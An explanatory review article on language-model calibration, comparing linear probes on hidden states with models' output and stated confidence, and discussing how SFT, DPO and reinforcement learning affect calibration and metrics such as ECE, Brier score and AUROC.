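# Calibrating language models: does training overwrite the internal uncertainty signal, and is it better to read it?

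## What does it mean to read or to train a model's uncertainty?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). People ask these models questions and act on the answers, some of which are wrong, so it is useful to have an estimated probability that each answer is right. This estimate is the model's confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right.

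The confidence a language model expresses often does not match how often it is right, usually because the confidence is too high. One remedy is to train the model further until its expressed confidence improves. Another is to leave its weights (the network's adjustable numbers) unchanged and use a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate the chance of a right answer from the model's internal computations. Further training alters the computations that a probe reads, and researchers disagree about how much of the useful information survives.

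In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow. The model reasoned in text, hedged, and ended with "York, 85", where 85 is its confidence on a scale from 1 to 100. A probe on the same run gave York a 0.665 chance of being right. Both numbers are too high for a wrong answer, though the probe's is lower, and they come from different places in the model.

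The probe computes its number from the model's hidden states. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and each layer computes a vector of a few thousand numbers, called a hidden state, for every token of the text so far. The internal signal is whatever information the hidden states contain about whether the answer is correct. Xi and colleagues read it at layer 24, at the last token before the final answer, after the reasoning had ended.

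After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Output confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, here "York". For multiple-choice questions, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen label by the total for all permitted labels, which excludes the probability assigned to irrelevant tokens. Open questions are harder because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer. "York" and "the city of York" can each get a low probability even when the model is confident about the city, as *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) describes. A common workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and take P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). One can also sample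 many answers and count how often York comes up, but this takes more computation.

Stated confidence is the number the model writes, here 85. The model generates it token by token, like the rest of its text. Nothing in this process forces the number to match the probability of "York" or the signal in the hidden states, although in principle it could, because the model computes it from hidden states.

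### Fitting a probe

A probe needs graded answers. Xi and colleagues took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions, collected the model's answers, and had another language model grade them against the reference answers. (They audited 700 of its grades by hand.) For each answer they saved the hidden state h at a fixed layer and position, with a label y: 1 for right, 0 for wrong. Then they fitted a logistic regression:

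p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a single offset. The term w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ converts w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1. For the York answer, w·h + b must have been about 0.69, since σ(0.69) is roughly 0.665.

Fitting means searching for the w and b that make this loss as small as possible, a formula that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) spells out for a probe of another property:

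−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to what happened. The term α‖w‖² penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and a few thousand examples could memorise its training answers. The language model's own weights do not change, so its answers stay the same.

The recipe leaves open which token and layer to read and what kind of probe to train. Xi and colleagues compared seven token positions and chose the one just before the answer. They read a single layer, but in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), averaging over the layers worked better than using any single one. Researchers make such choices on a separate set of validation questions, because choosing the layer that scores best on the test questions would overstate the probe's performance. Most probes are linear because larger ones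 tend to gain little and overfit. With 600 training examples per domain, logistic regression gave better-calibrated confidence than small neural networks in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). Usage of the word "probe" varies slightly, and Kapoor and colleagues use it for a small neural network on the last layer.

A probe that predicts correctness well may still be picking up something other than the model's own uncertainty. Even a classifier that sees only the words of the question could learn that rare names go with wrong answers. One check is to train such a text-only classifier and see how much the probe adds, as Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did for probes that detect harmful requests. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*,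 use a stricter check, selecting questions that one saved version of a model answers correctly and another gets wrong. Both versions get the same question, so its difficulty cannot explain a difference in confidence between them.

### What further training changes

Developers first train a base model to predict ordinary text, then turn it into an assistant through several stages of post-training. For OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the stages are supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studies this model and a few others because their developers published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage. Comparing these checkpoints can show what each stage did.

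In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate given responses. Write π for the probability the model assigns. For a prompt x and an example response y, the loss is

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

so each update raises the probability of the example's tokens. Pretraining uses the same loss on ordinary text.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. With π₀ for the model before this stage and β for a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts, the loss is

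−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Only the gap between the two ratios matters. If the probabilities of both responses fell by half, the loss would stay the same.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and a program or another model scores them. Training then raises the probability of tokens from responses that scored better than expected and lowers it for the others. In PPO and GRPO, the two most common algorithms, the size of this change depends on the "advantage", which is how far the score was above or below the expected score. Both algorithms also limit how much the model can change in one update. GRPO estimates the expected score from other responses to the same prompt.

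These objectives favour different levels of output confidence. Suppose that for some type of question, answer X is right 60% of the time and answer Y 40%, and nothing in the question shows which is right. The model gives X probability q and Y probability 1 − q. The average SFT loss on the true answers is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.6, the calibrated value. If RL gives one point for a right answer, the average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is largest at q = 1. Xie and colleagues argue on these grounds that SFT favours calibrated output confidence, while RL and DPO favour overconfidence. However, SFT calibrates only if its examples resemble the real task, and the limits on RL updates usually keep q well below 1. The argument also applies only to output confidence.

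None of these losses includes a term for the hidden states in the middle of the network. Training changes those states as a by-product of changing the output, and the effect on the internal signal has to be measured because it can't be derived from the formulas.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a choice about which numbers to train, so it works with SFT, DPO or RL, although it is often listed alongside them. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and the model computes with W + BA instead, where B and A are thin trainable matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With rank 8, the setting Kapoor and colleagues use, B and A together hold 65,536. The hidden states still change, because every layer above the added matrices receives different input. Removing BA restores the original model.

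### Measuring confidence on ten answers

Nearly every study uses the same three measures. For answer i, let pᵢ be the confidence, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n answers into bins of similar confidence and compares, in each bin k, the average confidence cₖ with the share of right answers aₖ:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |cₖ − aₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in the bin. Zero is perfect.

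The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)². A perfect score is zero, and always reporting a confidence of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

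Suppose six of ten answers are right, and Model A assigns a confidence of 0.95 to all ten. They fall in one bin, with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.6, so the model's ECE is 0.35. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one.

Model B assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of its six right answers and 0.8 to each of its four wrong ones. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups fall in different bins. The right answers contribute 0.6 × |0.9 − 1| = 0.06 and the wrong ones 0.4 × |0.8 − 0| = 0.32, so B's ECE is 0.38, slightly worse than A's. But in all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, B gives the right one higher confidence.

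Rescaling, which replaces each confidence value with another according to a fixed rule, shows the difference between A and B. Changing B's 0.9 to 1 and its 0.8 to 0 removes all error from its confidence values. A gives every answer the same confidence, so rescaling can only replace that constant with another. The best constant is 0.6, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

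| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 0.95 throughout | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Model A, rescaled to 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model B, 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Model B, rescaled to 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The kind of rescaling matters too. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the model's logits (its scores before they become probabilities) by one constant. For a yes-or-no probability, 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2 and 0.8 to about 1.4. Dividing these by a positive number keeps them above zero, so both confidences stay above 0.5, which is too high for B's wrong answers. A rule that can also shift the logits can lower that confidence enough, as can isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing step function. In practice, one fits the rule on some graded answers and tests it on others.

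So a low ECE alone is poor evidence of a useful signal, since a model that always reports its own average accuracy has an ECE of zero. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. With five bins instead of ten, 0.8 and 0.9 both fall in the top bin, and B's ECE drops to 0.26, which is lower than A's. Xi and colleagues use bins of equal width, Xie and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of answers, and Wang and colleagues use a smoothed version without bins. ECE values from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

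The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. AUROC ignores the scale of the confidence scores, but Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs* that it also depends on how well the model does the task. A confidence score can also reach a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it ranks several answers to the same question hardly better than chance. Xi and colleagues therefore also compute AUROC within each question.

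Some papers, including Laubrock's, convert AUROC into d′ = √2 · z(AUROC), where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUROC of 0.75 gives about 0.95. A negative d′ means the ranking is reversed.

### Lost, moved or unused

The claim that training "overwrites" a model's internal uncertainty signal can mean three things. The signal may be lost, so that no method can recover it from the hidden states. It may have moved, so that the hidden states still contain it but a probe fitted before the training no longer picks it up. Or it may be unused, so that a probe can read it but the model's output does not reflect it.

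To find out which, one first applies the old probe, with w and b unchanged, to the hidden states of the newly trained model. One then collects and grades fresh answers from that model and fits a new probe. The old grades can't be reused because the model now gives different answers and gets some questions right that it used to get wrong. Finally, one compares both probes with the model's output confidence on the same held-out answers.

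| | Old probe | Refitted probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal intact and used | works | works | about as good as the refitted probe |
| Moved | fails | works | may be good or bad |
| Lost | fails | fails | fails |
| Unused | may work or fail | works | worse than the refitted probe, even after rescaling |

A signal can have moved and also be unused, so the rows overlap.

Real results are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because an old probe can keep working even after training changes the hidden states. Tsatsos points out that the probe's score depends only on the component of h along w, so changes at right angles to w don't affect it. If the direction that separates the two classes rotates by 30° during training, the old probe can keep cos 30°, or about 87%, of the separation. In his tests on harmful requests, old probes performed almost as well after rotations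 of 17° to 35°.

Even a refitted probe can fail when the information is still present, because the information may sit at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. No finite set of probes can show that the information is unrecoverable, so in practice researchers accept the failure of fresh probes as evidence of loss. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives examples of both lost and moved information, for hidden-state contents other than correctness. In one case, freshly trained probes lost accuracy as well. In the other, existing probes fell to near chance within 1,500 training steps, although the information remained fully recoverable. Moved signals seem common after fine-tuning. In Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), retrained probes regained most of what old ones had lost.

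Mixed cases, where the old probe and refitted probes both lose accuracy, are the hardest to interpret. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through RL on programming tasks, using a probe for which item in the prompt belongs to which. The old probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted during training fell to 0.792. Ravulapalli and Chadha take the gap between the two final accuracies as evidence that the old probe fits the new model less well. They warn that it doesn't show how much of the drop came from lost information and how much from rotation, where the information remains but has moved, so the drop can't be split into 0.072 for loss and 0.078 for rotation.

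The verdict "unused" needs the most care, because a model can answer wrongly even when its output probabilities hold all the information about correctness that its final hidden state does. The model computes its output from that state, so the output may contain less of this information but cannot contain more. Ravulapalli and Chadha construct an example in which the truth Z is 0 or 1 and the model's scores for the two options are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always picks option 0. A probe gives the right answer wherever the model errs, but so would anyone who looked at the second score. Similarly, a calibrated probe would easily beat Model B on ECE but add nothing that rescaling the output could not supply. This happens outside constructed examples too. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a correction with a single adjustable parameter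 repaired many wrong answers. A fair test therefore compares the probe with the rescaled output.

### Training the answerer or training a judge

"Training for calibration" can mean two things. One is to train the same model that gives the answers. Xi and colleagues do this when they fine-tune a model to write an answer followed by a better-calibrated confidence score. The training can make the model's answers better or worse, and it changes the hidden states, so we have to ask whether the internal uncertainty signal was lost, moved or left unused.

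In the other, a second model or an adapter learns only to judge answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a new output to the model and fine-tuned the entire network to predict the label, which produced a separate judge of whether the original model would answer correctly. Because the fine-tuning changed the weights, this is not a probing result, though people sometimes cite it as one.

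Kapoor and colleagues compare three methods for judging answers that a model had already generated and a grader had marked. The first is their probe on fixed hidden states. The second adds LoRA matrices so that the hidden states can adapt to the judging task. The third also uses LoRA, but it states the task in words and takes its confidence from the probabilities of two tokens that stand for yes and no. Because the LoRA adapter is separable, one can switch it off to generate an answer and on to judge it, but this requires a second pass through the model.

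A judge of this kind cannot overwrite anything in the answering model or lower its accuracy. Much of the work presented as "probing versus fine-tuning" compares two judges of the same answers that differ only in capacity. A linear probe on a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable values, while a LoRA adapter typically has millions. The judge also doesn't have to share weights with the model it judges. Kapoor and colleagues found that capable models learn to rate other models' answers well, so a good judge can supply useful confidence scores without proving that a model knows its own limits.

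## Do hidden states show more about correctness than the model's output does?

Hidden states contain at least as much information about correctness as the output computed from them, but researchers disagree about how much more a probe can extract in practice. Much of the disagreement arises because they use different output scores as the baseline for their probes.

### Early findings

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues got reasonable confidence scores from the output alone by asking models whether their own answers were true. The same year, Collin Burns and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. They needed no labels because their method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on labelled statements and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM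 Knows When It's Lying*. The title suggests a model can have the right answer internally and output a different one.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this interpretation on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early open models. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, a probe on GPT-J was right 71.0% of the time. The model's own probabilities picked the right option 50.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the probe scored 62.5% and the output 61.8%. If the models were lying, there should be many questions on which the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong. Only CREAK had a significant number of these, and the probe also made many errors there. In many cases the probe did better because it was better calibrated on uncertain answers. Liu and colleagues thought better prompts would probably change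 the results, especially on CREAK.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues read the hidden states at the answer tokens. They reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. On new datasets, however, their probes did little better than the output logits.

### Forecasting: better probabilities, same ranking

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. For each question, the model reads news articles, reasons in text, and gives an answer with a probability. It is overconfident, as its stated probabilities average about 50% but its answers are right about 37% of the time. The researchers tried probes at all 36 layers and several points in the reasoning, and chose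 one that reads layer 21 late in the reasoning.

On 3,020 test responses, this probe was better calibrated than the stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. But it was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, since its AUROC was 0.756 and the stated confidence's was 0.758.

The calibration can improve without the ranking because the model's numbers were mostly in the right order but too high. When it stated about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 0.75 it was right 44% of the time. Rescaling these numbers (0.93 to 0.70, 0.75 to 0.44, and so on) would remove most of the error without any access to hidden states. A probe has this correction built in, since fitting it to graded answers also sets its scale, whereas the stated confidence in this comparison is uncorrected. The lower ECE is useful to anyone who needs good probabilities, but it doesn't show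 that the hidden states contain something the output lacks. (The two scores might still err on different questions, in which case combining them would help.)

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models and on mathematics:

| Model and task | AUROC, probe | AUROC, output | ECE, probe | ECE, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasting | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
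| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasting | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B after calibration training, maths | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

In the forecasting rows, "output" means the model's stated confidence. In the maths rows, it means the output score that did best on each measure. For AUROC, that is the probability of the response's tokens, and for ECE it is a rescaled score.

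On the two GLM models, general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, the probe also ranks answers better than stated confidence does. Some of this gain may come from responses whose reasoning already contained the answer or a probability. Without those responses, the gain is 0.110 on GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 on GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval includes zero. Token probabilities might also have been a stronger baseline than stated confidence.

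The maths results are better evidence of a real difference in ranking. The probes were trained on 3,999 problems from a standard training set and tested on 580 responses to harder competition problems. On Qwen3-8B before calibration training, the probe's AUROC is 0.143 higher than the token probabilities'. After calibration training, the probe still ranks answers better, but the rescaled stated confidence has the lower ECE.

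These probes may partly detect properties of the question rather than the answer. In the 8B forecaster, probes at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, reach an AUROC of about 0.76. The model may have largely computed its answer by then. But the probes could also be detecting how easy the question is, since this model is right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles contain the answer and only 26% to 33% of the time when they don't.

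### Recognising a type of question

The gap looks much larger for questions that have no answer. The SelfAware dataset mixes 2,338 answerable questions from existing quiz datasets with 1,031 unanswerable ones, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" A linear probe at layer 15 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separates the two types with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on each type). The model itself abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, so most of the information available in its hidden states seems to go unused.

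But the label describes the question, not the model's answer. Whether we invented mathematics is an open question for every model, while a trivia question about an obscure film has an answer that some models can give and others can't. Marking the film question as answerable is correct even if the model is about to make something up. So the 97.4% measures how well the hidden states separate two types of question, not how well they predict the model's own errors.

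The model's refusals fit this distinction. It abstains on 27% of the *answerable* questions, slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Some of these refusals may be sensible, because the model doesn't have the answer, but measured against the answerability label they all count as mistakes. (The abstention rates are rough, since a small language model did the judging and a hand check covered only 15 responses.)

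Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models in *Knowing When Not to Answer* and found that SelfAware is also an easy test. A classifier that uses only weighted word counts reaches an AUROC of 0.94, because the answerable questions come from quiz collections while the unanswerable ones were new, so the two types differ in style. Vocabulary doesn't explain everything, since probes still reached 0.81 to 0.92 after the researchers removed from the hidden states whatever word counts could predict. On maths problems that lack a necessary quantity, probes also worked well where word counts failed. Yet a probe trained on SelfAware did about as well as guessing on one set of these maths problems, with AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.57. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether the models represent the two kinds of unanswerability separately.

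They also used probes to decide when a model should abstain. This worked better than letting the model answer as usual, but worse than adding a one-line instruction to abstain to the prompt. A low abstention rate may therefore partly reflect the instructions in the prompt. Llama's 24.4% might be much higher with another prompt.

A probe can also detect an error in the model's input without predicting an error in its answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier step's result with a wrong number. In all five model set-ups, from 3 to 8 billion parameters, a probe detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98, while the best measure based on output probabilities scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The models' stated confidence was of little use because it collapsed to two extreme values with similar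 error rates.

On some of the problems with a wrong number, the model gave a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right. The same probe was close to chance at identifying these problems (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Goel and colleagues interpret this as showing that a probe can detect a corrupted context without predicting failure. The result is a good reason not to rely on such a probe to flag errors. However, they had trained this probe to detect wrong numbers, and every problem in the second test contained one. A probe trained on the failures might have done better.

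A probe trained on correctness labels can still learn something else. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is recalling a real association, since Obama's name often appears near Chicago, but the answer is wrong. When asked about a person it has hardly seen in training, the model guesses instead.

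To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A large change meant the answer depended on the association. On Llama 3 8B, existing detectors distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but distinguished errors driven by associations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69.

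A single AUROC can hide this difference. The dataset had 7,381 guesses and 1,406 association-driven errors, so a detector that scored 0.9 on the guesses and 0.6 on the association-driven errors would get about 0.85 overall. Association-driven errors made up about 29% of the errors on the most popular subjects but only 1% on the least popular, so if people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a detector will do worse for them than on this dataset.

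*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect a weak correctness signal. A model's hidden states must encode whether it is about to refuse, because they produce the refusal, but correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, which the model doesn't have to represent. In the small models tested, adding the hidden state improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best predictor based on the prompt, a gain within the noise. A model could still learn a correctness signal if it helped to predict text, but we can't assume that it does.

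### How the output baseline changes the result

*Inside-Out* (2025) has some of the best evidence for hidden knowledge. It tested three models on four types of fact, measuring how often a score ranks right answers above wrong ones for the same question, so recognising easy questions doesn't help. In all 12 combinations of model and fact type, a probe of the hidden states beat every score taken from the output. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because one output score did well, namely the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. Without that score, Llama would have seemed to have much more hidden knowledge.

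The choice of output score may also explain part of the large gap that Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues found in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026). They ran the model on fifty multiple-choice questions, pairing each question with each of its candidate answers, and averaged the difference between the hidden state for the right answer and those for the wrong ones. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose hidden state lay furthest along this average direction.

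The baseline was log-probability scoring, which computes how probable each candidate's text is as a continuation of the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using the direction instead raised accuracy from 44.4% to 66.5% for Gemma 2 2B and from 35.0% to 44.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. The gain was largest on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, at 38 to 52 percentage points across five models.

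These results suggest that the hidden states contain a lot of knowledge that the output lacks. But log-probability scoring is a weak test of what the output shows, because the probability of a text depends on its length and wording as well as its truth, and the model can't compare the options. One could instead show the model all the options, labeled with letters, and compare the probabilities of the letters, which removes both problems.

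Lettered scoring gives the model more information than the probe gets, since the probe scores each candidate without the others. Log-probability scoring is closer to a comparison on the same input. But to show that the hidden states are worth reading, the probe should have to beat the best answer we can get by asking the model.

On TruthfulQA, the output may lose information about correctness, because a model that has learned to predict human text will often give the popular wrong answer. However, a direction in the hidden states fitted to ordinary science questions didn't work there. It had to be fitted to fifty examples from TruthfulQA itself, so it may also reflect what that benchmark's true answers tend to look like.

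*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* closes much of an apparently huge gap with a single number. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The model answered YES every time and therefore scored exactly 50%. A probe, tested on logical structures it hadn't seen, had an AUROC of 0.964 and was right 89.8% of the time. (Because the model always answers YES, it is right exactly when the conclusion is valid, so a probe for validity is also a probe for correctness.)

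The model answers YES when the margin, which is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, is above zero. The margin was above zero on every problem, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information had therefore reached the output, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Moving the cut-off to about 2.9, a value fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the margins so that zero fell in the middle.

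Another test is to add the hidden states to a good output-based predictor and measure how much the predictor improves. Li, Ma and Wang did this for cybersecurity questions in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). Their baseline combined the answer, its form, its text, the prompt, and a set of confidence scores that included token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that run the same layers several times. The table shows how the probe's advantage changed in each case.

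| Study and model | Against a weaker baseline | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Qwen3-0.6B | 39.8 points more accurate than the model's answers | 8.8 points more accurate than answers with the new cut-off |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +0.060 AUROC when the baseline has the chosen option's text | +0.039 when it also has the full response |
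| *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* | +0.153 AUROC over token probabilities | about +0.05 when the baseline also has question features |

In the looped models, much of the probe's original advantage seems to have come from information about the question, since six simple question features removed about two thirds of the advantage (last row).

A probe's high score can also be misleading without a baseline for comparison. When Li and colleagues asked models to name entries in security catalogues, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states predicted invented entries with an AUROC of 0.944. But a classifier given only the entries' names reached 0.983, partly because the same names could occur in training and test data. Adding the hidden states to the full baseline improved its AUROC by less than 0.002.

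*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on hidden states to predict whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass. The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Length therefore can't explain the whole result, but this comparison doesn't show whether the probe predicts correctness better than token probabilities do, so it leaves open whether hidden states show more than the output. The probe does have the practical advantage of making its prediction before the model writes any code.

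*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) illustrates how well an output score can perform with little compute, although the paper's probe predicts sensitivity to misleading shortcuts in physics questions, not correctness. The probe clearly beat predictors based on text. But it beat a fitted score based on entropy, which measures how spread out the output probabilities are, by only 0.033 AUROC, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

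### What a better baseline doesn't explain

Hidden states sometimes still predict correctness better than the output does. In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test, hidden states improved even the strongest baseline by about 0.03 AUROC for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama, and the interval for Llama's improvement was well above zero. In the logic task, the probe's AUROC was higher than the margin's by 0.076 for the 0.6B model, but by only 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B. Still, on the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong, the probe gave the right verdict 63.4% of the time.

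The probe's lead over the margin was larger on a task that the model could only partly do. The 0.6B model had to check whether a proposed position was where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid. The margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, while a classifier that saw only the proposed position did no better than guessing. With four to six moves, the margin (0.538) and the probe (0.581) were both close to chance. Hidden states may therefore add most when a model has worked out part of an answer that its output doesn't yet reflect, but two small tasks aren't enough to establish this.

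*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found no advantage for probing hidden states when models wrote the conclusions themselves. For the 4B model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text.

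Probes generally rank questions better than they rank different answers to one question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* therefore also compared right and wrong responses to the same question, at a point where neither had yet stated an answer. The probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features. The probe may have been detecting information about the answer itself, or only how long the model would go on reasoning, since the right response also took longer to state its answer in 78% of a larger set of pairs. Similarly, a probe that works as well after further training as it did before may only be picking out the same hard questions.

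## How do SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning change output confidence?

Whether a probe is worth using depends on how good the model's output confidence is, and post-training changes that confidence a lot. RL and DPO usually push answer probabilities towards 0 or 1, which makes a model overconfident but often leaves the ranking of its answers mostly unchanged. SFT can bring the probabilities back in line with accuracy if its examples resemble the questions the model will face. Some comparisons of base and post-trained models find the opposite, probably in large part because researchers measure confidence differently.

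### What each objective does to a probability

In the earlier type of question, answer X is right 60% of the time and answer Y 40%. The model gives X with probability q, and training changes the log-odds of X, log(q / (1 − q)). These are 0 at q = 0.5 and grow without limit as q approaches 1.

In SFT on the true answers, the average push on the log-odds is proportional to 0.6 − q, so it is zero when q = 0.6, the calibrated value. But the answer frequencies in the training data may be unrelated to which answers are correct. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the mixture of value preferences in the training examples and measured the models' answer confidence on a scale where 0 means that all options are equally probable. After SFT, confidence was nearly 1 for a one-sided mixture and below 0.25 for a balanced one. After another of the post-training methods compared,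 it stayed above 0.85 for every mixture.

In RL with one point for a right answer, the average push is proportional to 0.2 · q(1 − q), where 0.2 is the difference between the average rewards of X and Y. This stays positive for every q between 0 and 1, but it shrinks from 0.048 at q = 0.6 to 0.002 at q = 0.99 because the model samples Y less often and has less to learn from.

Many RL set-ups also penalise departures from the starting model. With a penalty of weight β, the best trade-off multiplies the starting odds by exp(reward difference / β). For a reward difference of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the factor is e², or about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.60 to 0.92. Xie and colleagues used a β of 0.001 in the experiment described below, which makes the factor e²⁰⁰. At that setting the penalty hardly limits confidence, and the main limits are the length of training and the cap on each update.

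The DPO loss depends only on the scaled margin, which is β times the gap between the two log-ratios. The loss is 0.693 at a margin of 0, 0.127 at 2 and 0.018 at 4, and it keeps falling as the margin widens. If people disagreed about a pair, preferring X in 60% of comparisons and Y in 40%, the average loss would instead be lowest at a margin of 0.405, where σ(margin) is 0.6. But most pairs occur only once in the training data, with one verdict.

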